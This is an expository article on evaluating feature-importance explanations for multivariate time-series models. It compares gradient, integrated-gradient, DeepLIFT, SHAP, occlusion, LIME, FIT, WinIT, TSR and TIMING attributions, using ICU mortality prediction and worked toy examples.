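# Evaluating feature-importance explanations for multivariate time-series models, with masking tests on ICU mortality prediction

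## What a feature-importance explanation of a time-series model is, and why it is hard to check

A multivariate time-series model takes several quantities, each measured repeatedly over time, and predicts an outcome, such as whether a machine will fail or a patient will die. Many of these models are neural networks, which calculate their predictions using thousands of fitted numbers that mean nothing to a person individually. Researchers call them black-box models because people can see the inputs and the output but not why one leads to the other. A feature-importance explanation gives every measurement at every moment a score, which is meant to show how much that single value influenced a particular prediction.

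Such scores are easier to produce than to check. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, ran fourteen scoring methods on the same hospital records. The methods differed widely in which values they ranked highest, and it is hard to tell which ranking, if any, is right.

### One patient, 1,536 scores

The usual test case comes from intensive care. Over a patient's two days in the unit, monitors record heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature, and the laboratory reports lactate, sodium, potassium, platelets and other values at irregular times. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) sorted the readings into hourly blocks, averaged each feature's readings within the hour, and repeated the last laboratory result until a new one came in. Jang and colleagues used the same procedure with small changes. The result is a grid with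 one row per hour and one column per feature, from which the model estimates the probability that the patient dies in hospital. Tonekaboni and colleagues instead predicted whether the patient would die within the next 48 hours. The model that Jang and colleagues trained gave a probability of 0.898 for one patient who died and 0.020 for another who survived.

Some notation helps from here on. *T* is the number of time steps and *D* the number of features. The patient's grid is *x*, and *x*(*t*, *d*) is the value of feature *d* at time *t*. Each such entry is a cell, the smallest unit that receives a score. The model *F* turns *x* into one probability per class. There are two classes here, death and survival, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the patient who died has 0.898 for death and 0.102 for survival. Jang and colleagues use *T* = 48 and *D* = 32, which makes

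48 × 32 = 1,536 cells

for each patient. The count depends on how one prepares the records: the eight vital signs and twenty laboratory tests that Tonekaboni and colleagues describe would give 48 × 28 = 1,344. Far fewer of these cells hold fresh measurements. A laboratory test that comes back twice a day contributes about four real results over the two days, and the other 44 or so cells in its column are copies or filler.

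An attribution, written *A*(*F*, *x*), is a grid of the same shape as *x* with a score in each cell. A saliency map is this grid drawn as a picture, with darker colours for higher scores. The notation includes both *F* and *x* because the scores describe how one model handles one patient. The correct scores may be quite different for a retrained model or another patient.

A signed attribution gives a cell a positive score if it raised the probability of the class the model chose, and a negative score if it lowered that probability. A positive score therefore points towards death for the patient at 0.898, but towards survival for the patient at 0.020, because survival is the class the model chose for that patient. An unsigned attribution gives only the size of the effect. Most methods designed specifically for time series produce unsigned attributions. Jang and colleagues object that users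 typically want to know which cells supported the prediction, which unsigned scores do not show.

Most of these experiments use a recurrent network, which goes through the hours in order and updates a running numerical summary at each one. In the common variant with gated recurrent units (GRU), fitted "gates" control how much of the old summary the network keeps at each hour and how much it replaces with new information. A lactate value from hour 6 therefore goes through 42 further updates, mixing with later data, before the final prediction, so nobody can trace its share by looking at the network's weights.

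### Why a time series is harder to judge than a picture

Saliency maps first became popular for images, where a rough check is easy. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the grass, anyone can see that something is wrong. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, point out that people cannot check saliency maps for multivariate time series by eye in this way. Most people cannot judge whether a map is right to highlight potassium at hours 30 to 34. Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, describe an earlier tool that let people probe a time-series classifier freely and form their own understanding of it. In a user evaluation, non-experts could not make use of that freedom.

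Expert knowledge is only a partial help in checking these explanations. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) says that a map can build trust where the signal has well-known parts, such as the waves of an electrocardiogram (ECG), but warns that even specialists may struggle with less intuitive signals. They can struggle with ECGs too. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians looked at maps for a model that infers a patient's sex from an ECG, and they could not name any clinically meaningful waveform to which the model consistently reacted. This was a hard case, since doctors do not know how to read sex from an ECG, and the ten-second recordings may have spread the highlighting over many heartbeats. But an explanation would be most useful in a case like this, where the model has found something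 that the experts have not.

These explanations are hard to check partly because a single cell, one variable at one time step, may mean little on its own. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single time step carries no meaning in a signal like an ECG, where a cardiologist reads named waves and learns little from being told that "sample 137 was important". Two points of the same height can lie in different waves and mean different things. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) faces the same problem with a model that estimates heart rate from an optical pulse signal. Domain knowledge tells the researchers which oscillation should matter, but not which individual instants. The objection is weaker for hourly intensive-care data, because one lactate value does mean something to a doctor. It still applies when the relevant fact is a trend, such as blood pressure that falls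 over six hours without any single reading standing out.

Neighbouring hours also carry much the same information, so it is unclear what the correct importance score is. Suppose a patient's lactate is 5 in both hour 20 and hour 21, and a simple model outputs 0.9 if either value exceeds 4 and 0.2 if neither does. Replacing either value alone with a normal one leaves the output at 0.9, but replacing both lowers it by 0.7, to 0.2. One could credit that difference to hour 20, to hour 21, or split it between them, and the model's behaviour does not determine which is correct. Real records contain this pattern by construction, because repeated laboratory results fill many consecutive hours with the same number. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that when observations are correlated in time, removing a single measurement does not remove its effect.

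The same reading can also matter at one hour and not at another. A lactate of 5 in the third hour that returns to normal by the tenth suggests that the patient responded to treatment, while a lactate of 5 in the last hour suggests that the patient has not. A general ranking of features, such as one that puts lactate high and sodium low, misses this difference, and so does checking only whether the right features appear somewhere on the map.

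### What the model uses, what doctors expect, and what causes death

Readers of a saliency map easily confuse three different questions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose terms are now used well beyond that field, separates two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, which will produce convincing reasons with no guarantee that they are related to the model's decision. Similarly, in intensive care, a program could colour lactate and blood pressure dark on every map without using the model at all, and many doctors would find its maps sensible.

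A faithful explanation can also look wrong, as in a well-known example from pneumonia research. A rule-learning program trained on hospital records found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. A faithful attribution for a model trained on those records would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor would reject it as absurd. But the explanation would correctly describe the model, which could be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. Grading explanations by medical plausibility would penalize the one that exposed this fault.

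Something similar can happen in the hourly grid. Jang and colleagues put the same constant into every missing entry, so a model could learn to recognise hours without a test result. A faithful map might then highlight lactate cells for a patient whose lactate no one ever measured. The absence of a test can be informative, since doctors order tests when they are worried, but a reader could mistake the highlighting for a malfunction. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common types of laboratory test at two large Boston hospitals to find out how care processes such as test ordering affect the predictive value of the records. A later review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, states that the time of day when staff order a test predicts mortality, in some cases more strongly than the result. Routine samples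 go to the laboratory in the early morning, so a sample at an unusual hour often means that someone at the bedside has seen something alarming.

Attributions do not show what causes death, because a cell's score concerns only how the model's output would change if a number in the grid were different. Finding a cause requires knowing what would happen to the patient if something in the body or the treatment were different. Typing a normal lactate value into the record may lower the predicted risk, but it leaves the patient just as ill. Even without a black-box model, researchers confuse the workings of a hospital with those of the body. The same review reports that researchers first took the daily rise and fall of glucose in critically ill patients for a biological rhythm, until later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

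The confusion matters in practice. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a clinical review, warns that an appealing heat map can lead clinicians to accept a wrong classification. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* says that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least where legal consequences depend on it. This is a good reason to test faithfulness separately rather than infer it from a doctor's approval.

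### No answer key, and what stands in for one

A model's predictions can be checked against the record, which shows whether each patient died, but the record doesn't show which cells the model relied on. A panel of intensive-care doctors could mark the cells they consider important, but this would only test whether an explanation is plausible. Knowing which cells really carry information about death would not be enough either because, as Ismail and colleagues note, a model need not use all the informative features to predict well. If lactate and blood pressure both reflect the same deterioration, one network may rely on lactate and another on blood pressure with equal accuracy, and each then has its own correct attribution. The same difficulty arises with language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as something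 researchers can assess only through proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models, and calls it an open validation problem.

The most common proxy is masking, which means replacing the values of the highest-scoring cells with something uninformative, rerunning the model and measuring how much its output changes. If masking the top-ranked cells lowers the patient's predicted risk from 0.898 to 0.5, but masking the same number of low-ranked cells barely changes it, the ranking has evidently identified something the model uses.

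It is hard to find "something uninformative" to put in a masked cell. A network built for a grid of 48 by 32 numbers needs a number in every position, so a cell can't be left blank. Menadjiev and colleagues stress that a stretch of a time series has no natural "off" state, and even say that the choice of filler "is the explanation". If every feature is rescaled to have a mean of zero, as is common practice and as Tonekaboni and colleagues do, a zero stands for the average value across patients. Put a zero into one hour of a record in which blood pressure has been dangerously low all day, and the patient appears to recover for that hour and then collapse again. Each number is ordinary, but the sequence as a whole may resemble nothing in the training data, and the model's output on such an out-of-distribution input may mean little. Ismail and colleagues therefore point out that accuracy in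 a masking test may drop because the altered data is unlike the training data, and not because the cells that mattered were removed.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence, but none fully makes up for the lack of a known correct explanation. Some build synthetic data in which they plant the informative cells, then check whether those cells get high scores, though Jang and colleagues caution that a model may not have learned to use the cells its makers intended. Others run masking tests on real intensive-care records, where the informative cells aren't known in advance. Some examine the masking test itself, for example by changing the values that replace masked cells and checking whether the same methods still score best. Researchers also compare methods across clinical tasks and types of model to see whether success in one setting carries over to another. Some studies show the importance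 maps to clinicians or compare them with medical knowledge. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, regard user studies as the direct way to find out whether an explanation is useful, but such studies take a lot of time and money, and most developers of new methods rely on automated tests instead.

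## Methods that score cells by gradients, occlusion, Shapley values or shifts in the prediction

Attribution methods calculate a cell's influence on a prediction in different ways. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the cell, and others replace the cell altogether. Others average the cell's effect over many combinations of cells, read weights from inside the model, or track how the prediction changes from hour to hour. Saliency maps for the same patient differ partly because these methods measure different things, so two maps can differ even when both are calculated correctly.

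A toy model with two cells makes this concrete. Let *a* be a patient's latest lactate and *b* the latest breathing rate, both on a scale where 0 is the average across patients and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose the model calculates the probability of death as

*F*(*a*, *b*) = 0.1 + 0.1*a* + 0.2*ab*

The average patient has *a* = *b* = 0 and a probability of 0.1. A patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 has a probability of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. An explanation should show how much of the extra 0.5 comes from each cell. The split is not obvious, because 0.4 of this comes from the term 0.2*ab*, which is zero unless both values differ from the average.

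### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output rises when one cell increases slightly and everything else stays fixed:

*A*(*t*, *d*) = ∂*F*c(*x*) / ∂*x*(*t*, *d*)

Here *F*c is the probability of class *c*, usually the class the model chose. Software for training neural networks already calculates such rates, and one backward pass through the network gives all 1,536 of them. For the toy patient, the gradient is 0.1 + 0.2*b* = 0.5 for lactate and 0.2*a* = 0.2 for breathing rate. These are rates of change, not shares of the 0.5 rise in the prediction. A common adjustment multiplies each gradient by the cell's value, which gives 0.5 and 0.4. These add up to 0.9, well above the actual rise of 0.5.

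Gradients can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A mortality model may behave like this when a patient is so ill that small changes in the readings no longer affect the prediction.

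Gradients can also shrink in recurrent networks. The gradient for a reading from hour 6 is roughly a product of 42 rates, one for each later update. If each rate were 0.9, only about 1% of the original signal would be left. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that these vanishing gradients make importance scores worse in recurrent models. The tiny gradient correctly shows that a slight change at hour 6 would hardly affect the prediction, but a large change still might. SmoothGrad, a variant that Ismail and colleagues include in their benchmark, adds random noise to the record several times and averages the gradients. This steadies the scores, but they still reflect only records close to the patient's own.

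### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient over a whole path. They choose a baseline record *x*′ that stands for the absence of information, move in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's record, and collect the gradients on the way:

*IG*(*t*, *d*) = (*x*(*t*, *d*) − *x*′(*t*, *d*)) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*c(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*(*t*, *d*) dα

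The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's record. In the toy model, with the average patient as baseline, the path passes through the points *a* = α, *b* = 2α.

- For lactate, the gradient along the path is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2α = 0.1 + 0.4α. Its average is 0.3, and lactate moved by 1, so the score is 0.3.
- For breathing rate, the gradient is 0.2α. Its average is 0.1, and breathing rate moved by 2, so the score is 0.2.

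The scores add up to 0.5, the difference between 0.6 and 0.1. This property, called completeness, holds for any network whose output is smooth almost everywhere. A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing between 20 and 300 points.

The baseline has a large effect on the scores. Jang and colleagues note that time-series researchers typically set it to zero, which on rescaled data means the average patient at every hour. The factor *x* − *x*′ then gives a score of zero to any reading that equals the average, even if a normal lactate leads the model to predict that a patient with low blood pressure will survive. Completeness also requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's predictions for the patient and the baseline. If the all-average record had a survival probability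 of 0.95, the scores for the surviving patient at 0.980 would add up to only 0.03, and many of them could be large but nearly cancel because their signs differ.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that would separate a bad attribution method from a bad model or from the side effects of altering the data. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions. Another requires equal scores for two input variables that play the same role and have the same values. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets their conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness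 claims, and offer four other sets of axioms that do single out the method.

Even if a uniqueness proof is valid, people can still disagree about which axioms to choose. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input with value 1, because raising the other input would change nothing. Shapley values, described later in this section, give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

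### DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which also compares the patient with a baseline, called the reference, but uses one large step instead of the long path. It runs the network on both records, measures how much each unit's activity differs between them, and works backwards from the output. For each connection it calculates a multiplier, which is the contribution to the change in output divided by the change in input. Multipliers combine through the layers much as gradients do. In the example that climbs to 1 and then stays flat, moving from a reference of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, whereas the gradient would be 0. The contributions always add up to the difference in output.

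DeepLIFT's basic rule for nonlinear units, Rescale, can give misleading scores when inputs cancel each other. If a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, Rescale assigns all the importance to one of them, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and assigns half the importance to each input in this example.

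DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the finite differences it uses in place of gradients do not obey the chain rule, so two networks with identical outputs can receive different scores. This is a fault if an explanation should describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly one if it should describe how the network computes those outputs internally. Shrikumar and colleagues, who designed DeepLIFT, left open how to apply it to recurrent networks. Tonekaboni and colleagues and Jang and colleagues nonetheless test it on such networks, so a poor result there may reflect an adaptation that its designers had not worked out.

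GradientSHAP avoids relying on a single baseline. Its formula comes from expected gradients, a method that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed because a single reference is hard to choose:

*A*(*t*, *d*) = average of (*x*(*t*, *d*) − *x*′(*t*, *d*)) × ∂*F*c(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*(*t*, *d*)

For each draw, the program picks a random baseline *x*′, such as another patient's record, and a random point α on the path. Suppose half of the baselines for the toy patient are the average patient and half have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Against the average patient, lactate scores 0.3 and breathing rate scores 0.2, as before. Against the other baseline, lactate does not change, so it scores 0, and breathing rate scores 0.4. The averages are 0.15 for lactate and 0.3 for breathing rate.

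These scores add up to 0.45, the gap between 0.6 and the mean baseline output of 0.15. As *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains, they now describe the distance from an expected reference output rather than from one specific case. With few random draws, their sum only approximates this distance. Ismail and colleagues use a version that also adds random noise to the patient's record. Their benchmark includes the related method DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines.

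### Feature occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. It replaces a cell, reruns the model and records how far the output moves:

*A*(*t*, *d*) = |*F*c(*x*) − *F*c(*x* with cell (*t*, *d*) replaced)|

Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, predicted when intensive-care patients would start or stop treatments such as mechanical ventilation. They replaced one feature at a time with random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured the drop in AUC. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For predicting the end of ventilation, the largest drop was 0.30. This method gave each feature one score for the whole group of patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues adapted it to score individual readings by the change in one patient's prediction.

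Suresh and colleagues' raw data ran from 0 to 1, so random numbers in that range were at least possible values. On data with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same range would cover only average to moderately high readings. Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced augmented feature occlusion, which draws each replacement from the same feature's values elsewhere in the data to avoid unrealistic noise. Each replacement is a value that some patient really had, but it may not fit this patient. For example, a normal blood pressure drawn from someone else can land between two dangerously low ones. Feature permutation, another method in Ismail and colleagues' benchmark, similarly shuffles a feature's values among patients.

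Occlusion also handles shared effects badly because it replaces one cell at a time. Replacing the high lactate with zero lowers the toy patient's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, and replacing the fast breathing with zero lowers it to 0.2. The resulting scores of 0.5 and 0.4 both include the joint effect of the two readings, so occlusion counts that effect twice. When readings are duplicated, like the two high lactates in the earlier example, occlusion misses their effect and gives both a score of 0. The method needs a moderate amount of compute, with 1,536 reruns per patient for each round of replacements.

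### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one prediction and uses it as the explanation. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record, each with a random set of cells switched off, meaning replaced by some filler. It runs the black-box model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

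*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φ*M* *zM*

*M* is the number of cells, and *zi* is 1 if cell *i* keeps its value and 0 if it is off. The coefficient φ*i* is the score of cell *i*, and a penalty on complexity pushes many of these scores to zero.

For the four possible copies, the toy model outputs 0.1 with both cells off, 0.2 with only lactate on, 0.1 with only breathing rate on, and 0.6 with both on. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives lactate 0.3 and breathing rate 0.2, with φ₀ = 0. This fit predicts 0.5 for the patient, but the model's actual output is 0.6. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its scores can fail to match the output they are meant to explain.

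They propose Shapley values instead, which come from a problem in game theory about how to divide a joint profit fairly. One adds the cells to an empty record one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. Adding lactate first raises the toy output from 0.1 to 0.2, and adding it second raises it from 0.1 to 0.6. The average of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.3. Breathing rate adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.2. The general formula is

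φ*i* = Σ*S* [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*F*(*S* with *i*) − *F*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other cells, |*S*| is the number of cells in the set, and *F*(*S*) is the expected output when only the cells in *S* are known. Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only scores of this additive form that satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. For the two duplicated lactates, whichever becomes known first gets the full 0.7 and the other gets nothing, so each scores 0.35 on average, which is one defensible way to split the credit.

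Kernel SHAP finds the same values with LIME's procedure. It drops the penalty and gives each copy with *k* cells on the weight

(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cells out of *M*. The weight is infinite when all cells are on or all are off, which forces the formula to match the output in both cases. In the toy model the scores must then add up to 0.5, and the fit again gives 0.3 and 0.2. With 1,536 cells, all the copies that keep a single cell have a combined weight of 1, while all those that keep exactly half have a combined weight of about 0.003. Kernel SHAP therefore learns mostly from records that are almost complete or almost empty.

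The amount of computation grows so quickly because every cell can be on or off. Two cells allow 4 copies, twenty allow about a million, and 1,536 allow 2¹⁵³⁶, a number with 463 digits. Lundberg and Lee estimate that the full regression takes on the order of 2ᴹ + M³ steps for M cells. In practice, programs run the model on a small random sample of copies. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, use 200 for LIME. On a grid of 1,536 cells, 200 outputs could not determine 1,536 coefficients, so much of the result would depend on the penalty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting LIME explanations introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

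The altered copies are also unlikely to resemble real records. To estimate the output when some cells are unknown, Kernel SHAP usually fills them as though features were independent. In hourly data, this could mean alternating a patient's own lactate values with other people's. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that Shapley scores contain artefacts because the model was never trained on such combinations.

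### Attention weights

Some networks calculate attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the input feeds into the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues caution that in a recurrent network these weights can't be used directly as importance scores for individual readings, because they usually apply to internal summaries that already mix information from several hours.

RETAIN, a network designed for health records, learns two sets of weights, one for time steps and one for features. The time weights are positive and add up to 1, while the feature weights can be negative. The steps from the weighted input to the prediction are simple, so one can trace a signed contribution back to each reading. But RETAIN is itself a prediction model and can't explain an existing GRU network, so comparing it with integrated gradients may mean comparing explanations of two different models.

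Hila Chefer and colleagues developed a method for transformers, networks that consist largely of attention layers. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, so a connection scores highly only if the network attends to it and the prediction depends on it. In its usual form, the method keeps only the positive products, averages them over the parallel attention heads in each layer, and combines the layers. Because it drops the negative products, the scores do not show which cells lowered the predicted probability. The method also scores only the units that the network attends to, so if each unit is a whole hour, it ranks hours rather than cells.

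Fan and colleagues could apply this method only to the two of their three networks that have attention layers. They also tested GIM, which changes how gradients pass through attention and some other operations. GIM is meant to correct for self-repair, where later parts of a network compensate for a change to an earlier part and hide how important that part was.

### FIT and WinIT

Gradient methods, occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP do not explicitly model how readings depend on one another over time. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), by Tonekaboni and colleagues, scores each new reading by how much of the latest change in the prediction that reading can account for on its own.

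To measure change it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of class probabilities *P* and *Q*:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ*c* *P*(*c*) × ln(*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*))

It is 0 when *P* and *Q* are the same and grows as they move apart. Let *P*now be the prediction from all readings up to hour *t*, *P*before the prediction from those up to hour *t* − 1, and *P*d the prediction from those up to hour *t* − 1 plus only feature *d* at hour *t*. The score is

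*A*(*t*, *d*) = KL(*P*now ‖ *P*before) − KL(*P*now ‖ *P*d)

The first term is the total shift in the prediction in this hour, and the second is the part that remains unexplained once feature *d* is known. Suppose the probability of death rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in one hour, a total shift of 0.193. If the new lactate value alone would have brought it to 0.7, the unexplained part is 0.026 and lactate scores 0.167. If the new sodium value alone would have brought it to 0.45, the unexplained part is 0.258 and sodium scores −0.065.

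The minus sign means that sodium alone would have moved the prediction further from its final value, not that sodium lowered the risk in the full prediction. A lactate value that lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and alone would have lowered it to 0.3, would also score 0.167.

Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the score with two independent features and an outcome equal to 2*x*₁ + 0*x*₂ plus noise. Between time 0 and time 1, *x*₁ rises from 0 to 1 and the prediction shifts by *C*. Knowing *x*₂ does not help predict the outcome, so the whole shift remains unexplained and *x*₂ scores *C* − *C* = 0. Knowing *x*₁ is enough to make the full prediction, so none of the shift remains unexplained and *x*₁ scores *C* − 0 = *C*.

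*P*d is hard to compute because the model needs a value for every feature, not only *d*. FIT fills in the others with a generator, a second network that learns from the same records how readings usually develop. The generator uses the patient's history to estimate which combinations of values are likely in the next hour. FIT fixes feature *d* at its real value, samples the others several times given that value, runs the model on each version and averages the outputs. If lactate has just jumped, for example, the generator can supply the low blood pressure that often comes with it.

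This keeps the inputs realistic, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. For example, a model might use only lactate, in patients whose breathing rate rises whenever lactate does. If the generator is given a fast breathing rate, it will tend to draw a high lactate, which will move the prediction towards its final value and give breathing rate a positive score. The toy case with two features avoids this problem because its features are independent. FIT scores depend on the quality of the generator as well as on the model.

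FIT also measures only immediate effects. It compares predictions at the hour when a reading arrives, so if a lactate reading at hour 6 changes the prediction only at hour 9, when blood pressure falls, its score doesn't include that change. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that extending FIT to delayed effects would need a generator that covers several time steps. FIT can, however, score a group of features together, which is useful when heart rate and blood pressure are informative only in combination.

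Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, extend the idea to later predictions with WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). For a reading at hour *s* and a prediction at a later hour *u*, they remove the feature from hour *s* through hour *u* and measure the change in the prediction. They then repeat this from hour *s* + 1 and subtract:

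*I*(*s*, *u*) = change from removing hours *s* to *u* − change from removing hours *s* + 1 to *u*

Removing a feature at hour *s* alone would leave much the same information in the hours after it. WinIT therefore measures how much the prediction at hour *u* changes when the feature is removed from hours *s* to *u*, then subtracts the change when it is removed only from the hours after *s*. Suppose the predicted probability of death at hour 8 is 0.8, but would be 0.5 without lactate from hours 6 to 8 and 0.7 without lactate from hours 7 and 8. WinIT adds up the changes in both class probabilities, so the two changes are 0.6 and 0.2, and lactate at hour 6 scores 0.4 for this prediction. When *u* = *s*, there are no later hours to remove, so nothing is subtracted. The final score is the average over a window of predictions, for example those at hour *s* and the next nine hours.

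WinIT also needs a generator, which predicts the removed feature several hours ahead from the patient's earlier record. The generator does not use the other features' readings during the removed hours, although the model still receives them. A generated normal lactate may therefore be paired with a real collapse in blood pressure. FIT and WinIT both need a prediction at every hour. A network trained only on complete 48-hour records can still output a number after six hours, but its training gives no reason to trust that number.

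### Temporal saliency rescaling

Ismail and colleagues found that many methods identify the right time steps but highlight nearly every feature within them. To address this, they proposed temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), a three-step procedure that runs on top of another method, such as the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

1. Set all features at one hour to zero, recompute the whole saliency map, and add up the absolute changes in its scores. This is the time score of that hour.
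2. For each hour whose time score is above a threshold, set one feature to zero, recompute the map and add up the changes again. This is the feature score.
3. Multiply the two scores to get the importance of the cell.

The pseudocode describes the second step as masking a feature at a given hour, but its formula sets the feature to zero at every hour. If each feature has a single score for the whole record, each cell's final score is its hour's score multiplied by its feature's score. For a patient whose lactate mattered at hour 3 and blood pressure at hour 40, the map would also highlight lactate at hour 40 and blood pressure at hour 3.

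The procedure measures how sensitive a saliency map is rather than directly measuring how sensitive the prediction is, so a poor underlying method can distort its scores. A direct implementation on a 48 by 32 grid could also need 48 + 1,536 = 1,584 extra maps per patient, or nearly 80,000 gradient calculations if each map uses integrated gradients with 50 points. The threshold reduces this number by skipping unimportant hours. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) also multiplies a time score by a feature score, but calculates both from the change in the model's output when random values replace the inputs. This takes one run of the model per masked input and doesn't depend on another attribution method. For the feature score, it masks only one cell at a time, so it has the same difficulty with duplicated readings as occlusion.

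### TIMING

Jang and colleagues change the path used in integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, the ordinary path shrinks every cell in proportion, so halfway along it every reading is half as far from the average as it really was. They object that the model may never have been trained on such records, so its gradients there may mean little. They also object that neighbouring hours shrink together, so the path never tests how the prediction changes when a pattern over time is disrupted.

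Their method, TIMING, leaves randomly chosen parts of the record untouched. A mask *M* has a 1 for each cell that shrinks and a 0 for each cell that keeps its real value, and the points on the path become

α × (*M* ⊙ *x*) + (1 − *M*) ⊙ *x*

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. The score of a cell is its integrated gradient, averaged over random masks in which that cell shrinks. Jang and colleagues first tried choosing each cell independently, a version they call RandIG. TIMING instead builds its masks from segments of consecutive hours, by default 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours each. A lasting fall in blood pressure can then stay intact while other parts of the record shrink. In practice the program draws a new mask at each point along the path, so the method costs little more than integrated gradients.

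Retained cells keep their true values, so each point on the path is at least as close to the patient's real record as the corresponding point on the ordinary path. The resulting record can still be unrealistic, because a reading may jump within an hour in a way that the original did not where a retained segment meets a shrunken one. Segments produce fewer such jumps than independently chosen cells, which is the main reason to expect them to work better.

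The scores no longer add up to the change in output. The toy model shows why when each cell is equally likely to shrink or keep its value. When both cells shrink, lactate scores 0.3, as before. When breathing rate stays at 2, lactate's gradient is 0.5 along the whole path, so lactate scores 0.5. Its average score is 0.4. Breathing rate scores 0.2 and 0.4 in the two corresponding cases, for an average of 0.3. The averages total 0.7, although the output rose by only 0.5, because when one cell keeps its value, the other gets full credit for their joint effect. Jang and colleagues prove that completeness need not hold and accept this in order to consider many contexts. A user can still rank the cells and see the direction of their effects, but a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that a cell contributed 0.4 to the probability.

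### Signs, access and fillers

The table describes each method's scores and requirements in these studies. "Outputs only" means that the method works on any model users can run, even if they can't inspect its internals.

| Method | Does the sign show direction? | Access to the model | Baseline, filler or generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | Gradients | None |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Gradients | One baseline, usually zero |
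| DeepLIFT | Yes | Activity of every layer | One reference record |
| GradientSHAP | Yes | Gradients | Many baselines, drawn at random |
| Feature occlusion | No | Outputs only | Zero or random noise |
| Augmented occlusion | No | Outputs only | Values of the same feature from the data |
| LIME | Yes | Outputs only | Filler for cells that are off |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | Outputs only | Typical values or draws from the data |
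| RETAIN | Yes | Must itself be the prediction model | None |
| Chefer's method | No | Attention weights and their gradients | None |
| FIT | No | Outputs at every hour | Generator for the other features in the same hour |
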